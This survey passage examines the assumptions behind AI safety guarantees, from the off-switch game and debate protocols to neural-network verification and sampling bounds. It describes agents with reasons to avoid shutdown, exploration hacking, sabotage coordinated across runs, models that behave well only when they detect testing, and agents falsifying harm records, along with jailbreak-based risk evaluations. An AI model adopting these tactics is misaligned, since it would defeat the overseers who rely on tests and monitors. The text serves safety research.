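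The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized machine learning for writing models and proofs, and moved the money to the mathematical toolkit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help.

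ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. The earlier plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer way to deploy it. In Dewar's terms, this was a load-bearing assumption about the world. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had falsified it within two years. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

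ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2026) offers £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and plans to have an independent team attack the software every eight weeks. ARIA argues that an attack sent over a network can only exploit how code behaves on hardware, so engineers can in principle describe everything such an attack could do. This argument doesn't cover attacks that trick people, exploit misconfigured systems, compromise suppliers or measure physical side effects such as power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

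The change moved the programme towards the kind of closed domain where critics had said formal guarantees could work. This is only weak evidence that the critics were right about the physical world, because ARIA's stated reason was the speed of AI progress, not a failed attempt at modelling. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But she acknowledges in a letter encouraging applicants, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", even when AI speeds up the search for proofs.

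According to Ammann's thesis, the programme aims to produce demonstrations on consequential systems before it ends. ARIA cites an older American programme, HACMS, as its precedent for verified software surviving expert attack. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017 and included a helicopter's flight-control software. In November 2026, ARIA still promised on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the winning cybersecurity teams "in the coming months".

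## What do theorems about alignment itself assume?

Some researchers have tried to prove things about an AI system's own aims or honesty, for instance that it will let people switch it off, that it will refuse harmful actions, or that training will make it truthful. These conclusions are closer to what people usually mean by alignment than a proof that a system will stay within a spending limit. They depend on assumptions about how the system reasons and how good human judgement is.

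### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would do better to leave its switch working. Their agent tries to produce the best outcome for a human but is uncertain what the human would value. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

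Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with 0 as the value of switching off, and let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The agent's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over the agent's uncertainty. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and blocks it if *U* is negative. Deferring to such a human keeps every good outcome and removes every bad one, so Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive if the agent gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

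Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order of toner. It calculates that the order is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Ordering without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes is worth 6, because the owner blocks the order whenever it is bad. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth

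0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the owner is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, so an agent acting in the firm's best interest will order the toner without asking.

If the order is good with probability *p* instead of 0.6, deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. When *p* is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the owner must be wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 99% sure will defer only to an owner who errs in fewer than 1% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case: an agent that is certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a richer version of the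 game.

Deferring is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the agent decides whether its owner is more like a competent adult or a toddler, and it may decide badly. Suppose carrying out a good order is worth 10, carrying out a bad one is worth −10, and being switched off is worth 0. The agent puts the chance of a good order at 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.6, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts, when acting is really worth 2 and deferring 5. Making the agent less confident in general would help here, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants becomes less useful. They recommend that designers represent the uncertainty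 accurately, which makes calibration a load-bearing assumption.

The game also assumes that the human is the agent's only source of information about *U*. If the agent could disable the switch, learn the order's true value from the firm's accounts at no cost, and then decide, it would get 6, which is more than 6 − 10*e* for any owner who ever makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the agent have different information, the agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and the agent wants exactly what the human wants. It also shows that giving either side more information can make the agent defer less.

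All of this assumes that the agent already wants what is good for the human. If it has some other fixed goal, the human's decision gives it no information about how to achieve that goal, and the off switch only interrupts it at random. The theorem doesn't cover how to train an agent with the right aim. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents with settled goals are the usual case in practice, but it offers no theorem and acknowledges rival views. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) comes closer to addressing the training problem. It proves conditions under which a learned judgement that takes others into account passes from one network to another and survives further learning, but only in a finite world.

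The conclusion from the off-switch game also covers only one decision about tolerating correction, which is just one part of being "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the original definition, under which a corrigible agent also doesn't manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

Another proposal would give an AI the goal of shutting down. An AI that could escape from an inner enclosure would then do so to press its own off button, which would warn its developers before they built anything dangerous. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme. The theorem explicitly assumes that, for every dangerous level of capability, developers first test a somewhat weaker AI, that this AI presses the button,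 and that people then immediately stop creating stronger AI. The last assumption, which concerns companies and governments, is probably the hardest to support.

### A cautious bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, take a different approach that doesn't depend on the agent's aims. A separate predictor puts an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the bound is too high. They compare this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority, so they use the most pessimistic member's prediction, which never understates the risk because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

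In the mathematical version, each theory *i* has a prior probability P(*i*), set before there are any data, and a posterior probability, updated as observations arrive. The predictor ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let *i*\* be the true theory. If α < δ · P(*i*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

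true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

Suppose the firm's delivery drone has three theories of the wind on a route, each with a prior of 1/3. After some flights, the situation is as follows.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the next flight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Breezy | 0.25 | 2% |
| Gusty | 0.05 | 30% |

The average predicted failure probability, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2.1%. With α = 0.01, the predictor keeps all three theories and the bound is 30%, which would probably ground the drone. With α = 0.1, it drops "gusty" and the bound falls to 2%. The smaller bound has a weaker guarantee because δ must be more than α divided by 1/3. The guarantee holds with a probability of just under 97% for α = 0.01 and just under 70% for α = 0.1.

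The proof uses the fact that a gambler who starts with 1 pound and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior, like the gambler's money, doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, and the predictor keeps the true theory because the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1. The most pessimistic theory kept is then at least as pessimistic as the true one.

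Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It holds once there are enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give that number, so the firm couldn't tell when to start relying on the bound.

The load-bearing assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, its prior is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior then settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how badly a theory predicts the data. The closest theory may still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose flights really fail 1% of the time, but the list contains only a theory that predicts 0.1% and another that predicts 10%. After 200 flights with two failures, the data favour the 0.1% theory by about 94,000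 to 1. For any ordinary α, the predictor would soon drop the 10% theory and report a bound ten times too low, and more data would further raise the posterior probability of the 0.1% theory.

A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it gives each theory a smaller prior. With a million equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00000005. The predictor would then keep some very implausible theories, and one of them would forbid almost anything.

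This trade-off appeared in an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options that paid a reward but "exploded" if the reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, while explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. Small risks also added up, because the agent could take up to 25 actions in a row. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%.

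Records of harm are another weak point. One theory might say that a variable shows when harm has occurred, and another that it shows when someone has recorded harm. No observation can distinguish the two while the records are accurate. If the agent finds a way to falsify the records, the data will start to favour the second theory, under which a harmful action counts as safe if no harm is recorded. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could prevent the first act of tampering, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm, because until then the guardrail will probably still give weight to both theories. They leave open how to calculate the posteriors for realistic theories, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that only approximates those posteriors.

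### Rewarding honesty through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a human judges, and the winner gets a reward. The hope is that people can judge a dispute about one small step even when they can't check the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can look up.

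Early versions of debate had a serious flaw. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but the dishonest one claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't show where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

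In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge what remains. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each assertion that a range contains no factor a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the false assertion either, so it can't show that any estimate is far off and gets very little reward.

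An honest prover can also lose if its argument is fragile. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means flipping a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each supporting study flips with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, flipping any one of the 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. A proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 1,000.

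Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the debate, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly. With *d* = 3, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only about 1 in 6 million for ρ = 50, which is a very weak training signal. They also prove that any prover's average reward is at most its rate of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover therefore can't gain more than this error on average by lying.

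Stability is needed only to guarantee that honest provers win, not to limit a dishonest prover's reward. If nobody can find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

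*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves the result for the same class of problems. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims. The other either wins by showing that the argument is too fragile or disputes a subclaim picked at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the claim about the drug is false, at least a quarter of the studies listed in its support don't support it, so a random pick finds a lie with probability at least 1/4. Over three levels the chance is at least 1/64, and about 300 debates would expose the lie with over 99% probability. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements if each level had 99 studies or subclaims. Honesty is now the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does.

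Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers with no known structure. Fragile arguments therefore limit every such protocol, and any substantial improvement would require assuming more about how people judge.

Debate theory usually assumes that the AI's advantage over people is computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage may lie more in facts the AI has learned and people haven't. But a debate has to end in a subclaim that a human can judge. If an AI has seen a million supplier contracts and judges from that experience that one is a bad deal, there may be no small step for the owner to check.

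Debaters also have some freedom in what they say even when the verdicts are correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can keep winning with statements that are all accurate to within the protocol's tolerance, while choosing them to convey information about something else. Even if it conveys very little in each round, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, an agent debating whether one supplier is reliable could slant its estimates slightly to shape the owner's view of a rival. The paper proposes a check for persistent slant across rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't rule out others.

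### From a debate theorem to a safety case

A theorem about the rules of debate doesn't by itself show that a trained system is honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest of the argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre, sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours, and is then reset. They want to show that it won't sabotage the research, and they define honesty as giving correct answers. The argument makes four claims:

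- training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could do much better by changing its strategy;
- in such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases;
- the error rate stays low during deployment;
- the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The debate theorem supports the second claim, assuming that human judges, or the models that imitate them, have no serious systematic bias. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but mistakes they share would not.

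The first claim has the largest gap. A model might deliberately avoid certain good strategies so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The model's rewards would then level off as if it had reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to rule this out. They list some ideas, such as continuing to train the estimator against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward drops.

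The agent's honesty during deployment depends on continued training. The developer uses debate to evaluate every action and regularly retrains the agent on the results, so an agent that behaved well only because it was in training would never have a safe time to stop behaving well. But retraining comes after a mistake, so it works only if the first few mistakes are survivable.

That is the fourth claim, and an example shows what it requires. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions with an average error rate of 0.1%, so the agent makes 10 bad actions on average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each bad action is the worst available. If sabotage takes 100 bad actions and errors are independent, it will essentially never happen. If the agent can concentrate its errors in a few runs, the average guarantees only that at most one run in ten contains 100 or more. If sabotage takes 5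 bad actions, the argument fails in both cases. Ten runs that could coordinate would also have 100 bad actions between them on average, so the argument depends on resets between runs preventing coordination. METR's finding that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated is a reason to test that assumption carefully.

When a single action could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims fail. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for the low-stakes case. Its main value now is probably to show which research is missing.

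### No general test for alignment

Some critics argue that no amount of research will produce a general guarantee. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites results that verifying even simple properties of some neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method handles every case quickly. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, verification is undecidable, so no procedure always gives the right answer, however long it runs.

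The underlying result is Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment by assuming a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A program is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

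The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a verifier always determines correctly whether a payment program obeys the 1,000-pound limit. A programmer can then use a standard trick to write a payment program that runs the verifier on the program's own code. If the verifier returns "yes", the program pays 2,000 pounds. If it returns "no", the program pays nothing. Either way the verifier is wrong, so no such verifier can exist.

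Melo and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. The firm needs only one gate, which can reject any candidate that comes without a proof, so it doesn't have to classify every possible program. Dafny works this way. It will reject some safe programs, but that is consistent with Rice's theorem. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that people can solve narrow, well-specified problems.

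### Systems built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and requiring every system to halt after a finite number of steps. A basic neural network with a fixed number of layers already does this. If its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. The question is then decidable but impractical to answer, because a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

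Their more practical suggestion is to filter the outputs. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any the judge rejects with one it accepts, such as a refusal. The judge therefore accepts every final output, whatever the network does. The firm's gate is this kind of filter.

Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop. Each call to the model may end but the loop might not, in which case a judge that waits for a final output would never receive one. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps. The judge would also have to check the agent's actions during the run, since approval at the end would come too late for a payment.

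The title of their paper overstates one point, because halting makes alignment decidable only if the size of the inputs is also limited. For example, a program could take a number *n*, simulate another program for *n* steps, and give a forbidden output if the simulated program has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives the forbidden output means deciding whether the simulated program ever stops, which is Turing's halting problem and is undecidable. Real systems do have input limits, so this doesn't undermine the proposal.

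A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to write the judge function. This is the specification problem again, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge they don't solve. Großmann's stronger arguments are about this problem rather than undecidability. People disagree about values and change their minds, sometimes because of AI, so there may be no fixed function to write down.

Großmann also argues that success with one system may not be enough, because rare failures add up over many uses and properties of single systems don't automatically carry over to groups. If the firm runs two purchasing agents, each with its own gate and a valid proof of a 1,000-pound daily limit, together they can spend 2,000 pounds in a day. The firm can fix this by putting both agents behind one gate, because it knows that total spending is what matters. But many of the harms that worry Großmann come from interactions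 that nobody has thought to limit.

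## What do guarantees about a model's outputs assume about its inputs?

A gate restricts what an agent can do, whatever its model outputs. Other guarantees are about the outputs themselves. Neural-network verification proves that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated region. Statistical guarantees bound how often a model fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Either guarantee applies in deployment only if the model's inputs come from the stated region or distribution.

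### Bounds for a tiny network

Suppose the firm's delivery drone uses a very small network to decide whether to brake. It takes two sensor readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and calculates

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The drone brakes if *y* is at least 1. An engineer wants to prove that it brakes whenever *x*₁ is between 1 and 3 and *x*₂ is between 1 and 2.

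The simplest method pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 2 and 5, so *h*₁ is too. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 2, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 2, and *y* is at least 2 − 2 = 0. This bound is correct but too weak to show that the drone brakes. The calculation combines the smallest *h*₁, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 1, with the largest *h*₂, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 3, and *x*₁ can't have both values in the same input.

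One remedy is to split the region. If *x*₁ is between 1 and 2, then *h*₁ is at least 2 and *h*₂ at most 1. If *x*₁ is between 2 and 3, then *h*₁ is at least 3 and *h*₂ at most 2. In both halves *y* is at least 1, which completes the proof. The other remedy is to keep track of how *h*₂ depends on the inputs. For *z* between −1 and 2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line 2(*z* + 1)/3, so

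*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/3 = (*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ − 2)/3.

The right side is smallest when both readings are 1, where it equals 4/3. This proves the property without splitting, although the true minimum of *y* is 2.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. Splitting can always tighten the bounds, but each split can double the number of pieces, so verifiers often run out of time on large networks.

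### Inputs outside the region

If the first sensor reads 3 and the second reads 0.3, *y* is 3.3 − 2.7 = 0.6 and the drone doesn't brake. The theorem is still true, because 0.3 is outside the region. With two readings, the firm can add a line of ordinary code that brakes the drone whenever a reading is out of range.

Specifying the inputs is harder with photographs, because nobody can write down the region of all images that show an obstacle. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network gives the same answer for a test image and for every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, such as 2/255 of the brightness range. These proofs will almost never apply to a new photo from the drone, because it is unlikely to be that close to a test image. The firm could run the verifier on each new photo, if it had time, or use the share of test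 images that passed as an estimate for new ones, which would depend on statistical assumptions.

Language has a similar problem. One of the competition's benchmarks turns a sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space and takes the smallest box that contains them. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier assigns the same label to every point in the box. This could show, for instance, that the classifier recognizes many versions of the question "Are you a robot?" But a user may word the question in a way that falls outside the box, which the proof doesn't cover.

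Larger regions also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, one classifier labeled 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a classifier of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

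### The arithmetic that was proved and the arithmetic that runs

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. A program that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. If that result were the drone's *y*, only the second program would brake. Large networks perform millions of additions, and different chips and software libraries do them in different orders.

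In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error can invalidate a certificate. They dimmed a test image until a verifier only just certified it, found the image in the certified region that came closest to changing the answer, and then made tiny random changes until the running network misclassified it. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same arithmetic and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast but less precise implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

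Their dimmed images were close to the edge by design, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar failures for unaltered test images. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An engineer is unlikely to build such a network by accident, but the firm might download one that somebody else built on purpose.

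Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding error, because in some networks the error may be larger than the margin. A verifier can instead track the rounding error at every step, but its proof then applies only to implementations that round in the way the proof assumes. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network to coarse values, so that rounding the result removes the error completely.

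The gap still caused problems in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small amount, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. The organizers now require a counterexample's input to obey its limits exactly and run it on one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that this version also rounds, so borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere.

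### How far verifiers reach

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight in the previous competition, which is described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108.

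These results are strong, but the 94% doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a network in commercial use, because the people who proposed the problems also chose them and set the time limits. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. One benchmark tests verifiers on vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models. Its designers kept its two networks small to make verification feasible, so they have at most 76,000 parameters, while even a small language model has billions.

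The guarantees also assume that the verifiers are correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

For large models, developers mostly rely on sampling. Suppose the firm gives its language model 3,000 invoices, drawn independently at random from those it usually receives, and the model reads every one correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

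(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and smaller for any larger *p*. The firm can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if many firms ran such tests, at most 5% would get a bound below their true failure rate. This risk should be included when adding up the ways a guarantee can fail. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to tests in which some trials fail. *COIN* (2025) explains its upper bound as the largest failure rate under which the observed result is plausible.

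With no failures in *n* trials, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 invoices were 100 near-copies of each of 30 originals, they would give the firm little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the bound is about 9.5%.

The bound also assumes that invoices in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Suppose the firm knows only that no invoice will be more than 50 times as frequent as it was in testing. If D(*x*) is the probability of invoice *x* in the test and E(*x*) its probability in use, the new failure rate is

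sum of E(*x*) over misread invoices ≤ 50 × sum of D(*x*) over misread invoices = 50*p*.

The bound therefore rises from about 0.1% to about 5%. For example, suppose the model misreads every invoice in euros, and one invoice in 2,000 is in euros. A test of 3,000 invoices would miss the problem about 22% of the time. If the firm then takes on a French supplier and one invoice in 40 is in euros, the failure rate rises from 0.05% to 2.5%. To keep the bound at 0.1% despite a 50-fold shift, the firm would need about 150,000 trials without a failure. It would also need a reason to believe the figure of 50, such as a contract that limits which suppliers it uses, because the test provides no evidence for it.

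Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to give each new case a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one would have been equally probable in any other order. This assumption no longer holds once the firm's mix of suppliers changes.

### Chosen inputs and recognized tests

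An adversary can remove the bound altogether. Suppose the model misreads only one invoice layout, which makes up one in ten million of the firm's usual invoices, so the firm will almost certainly never see it in testing. A fraudster who discovers the layout can use it every time, which raises the failure rate on the fraudster's invoices to 100%. The layout is then ten million times as frequent as usual, far beyond a fixed factor such as 50. A proof for every input in a region holds however often each input occurs, so the adversary has to find an input outside the region or exploit the arithmetic.

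The bound also disappears if the model can detect when it is being tested. Moon and Varshney point out that the models with planted behaviour that survived safety training did so by distinguishing training from deployment. If the firm's model reads invoices correctly only when it detects a test, all 3,000 trials will succeed whatever it does in use, and running more trials won't change that. In the formula above, the signs that reveal a test are part of the input. An input without them had probability zero in testing, so no multiple of that probability can cover its frequency in use. The firm could make its tests look more like real work, but it would then have to assume that the model can't detect the remaining differences. It could also apply sequential tests to failures during operation, if it assumes that the first failures are tolerable.

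### BEAVER: the probability of a bad answer to one prompt

Sampling is also weak when the prompt is fixed and the uncertainty is in the answer, since a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that if none of the sampled answers is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer is zero. We then can't tell from the samples whether the model never gives a harmful answer or rarely does.

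*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability from the model itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. BEAVER extends the most probable partial answers first, multiplies the probabilities of their tokens, and passes each finished answer to a program that checks whether it is acceptable.

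In one of BEAVER's examples, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one answer that deletes files, with a probability of 0.09. It has not resolved the remaining 0.33, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.58 and 0.91. These bounds have no confidence level because BEAVER adds up probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample.

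These bounds hold for one prompt, one set of weights and one way of choosing tokens (sampling at "temperature 1", which uses the model's probabilities unchanged). To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 at random for each of three tasks, from a distribution that combines ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to make a model misbehave. They counted a prompt as risky if they could show with BEAVER that the model gives an unacceptable answer more than 10% of the time. The results below are lower bounds, at 95% confidence, on the share of risky prompts for five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

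| Unacceptable answer | Share of prompts that are risky |
|---|---|
| Reveals an email address from a leaked Enron collection | At least 42% for every model |
| Completes code insecurely | At least 27% for every model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Contains toxic text | At least 83–90% for three models, 26% and 14% for the other two |

Prompts that BEAVER certified as safe were less common, and "safe" allows an unacceptable answer up to 10% of the time. On the toxicity task, it certified 142 of the 300 prompts as safe for the best model and at most one for each of the three worst. The answers were also short, at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. The number of possible answers grows so quickly with length that a full report, or a day's work by an agent, is far too long to certify this way. The verdicts also depend on the accuracy of the program that judges the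 answers, which for toxicity was itself a learned classifier.

Developers often judge a reasoning model's safety by the reasoning it writes before its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, BEAVER showed that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check.

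### C3LLM: the risk in a conversation

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) introduced C3LLM in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* to bound the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer at some point in a conversation. It requires only sending questions to the model, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. They used 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they collected 100 questions related to a harmful goal but less harmful themselves.

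A conversation is a random sequence of these questions, and the distribution depends on how the next question is chosen. One distribution picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak. Another moves between questions with similar meanings, and a variant ends close to the harmful goal. The last adapts to the model's responses, tending to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. For each scenario and distribution, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

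DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5% in the cybercrime scenarios with random questions and tricks. Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.1% to 10.6% for chemical and biological weapons, but 19.5% to 46.7% for cybercrime under the adaptive distribution. Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest, 0% to 7.1% in some of the cybercrime tests. No model could have done better, because 50 conversations without a failure give exactly that interval. Most developers would still find a 7% chance of a catastrophic answer unacceptable, and ruling it out would take many more conversations.

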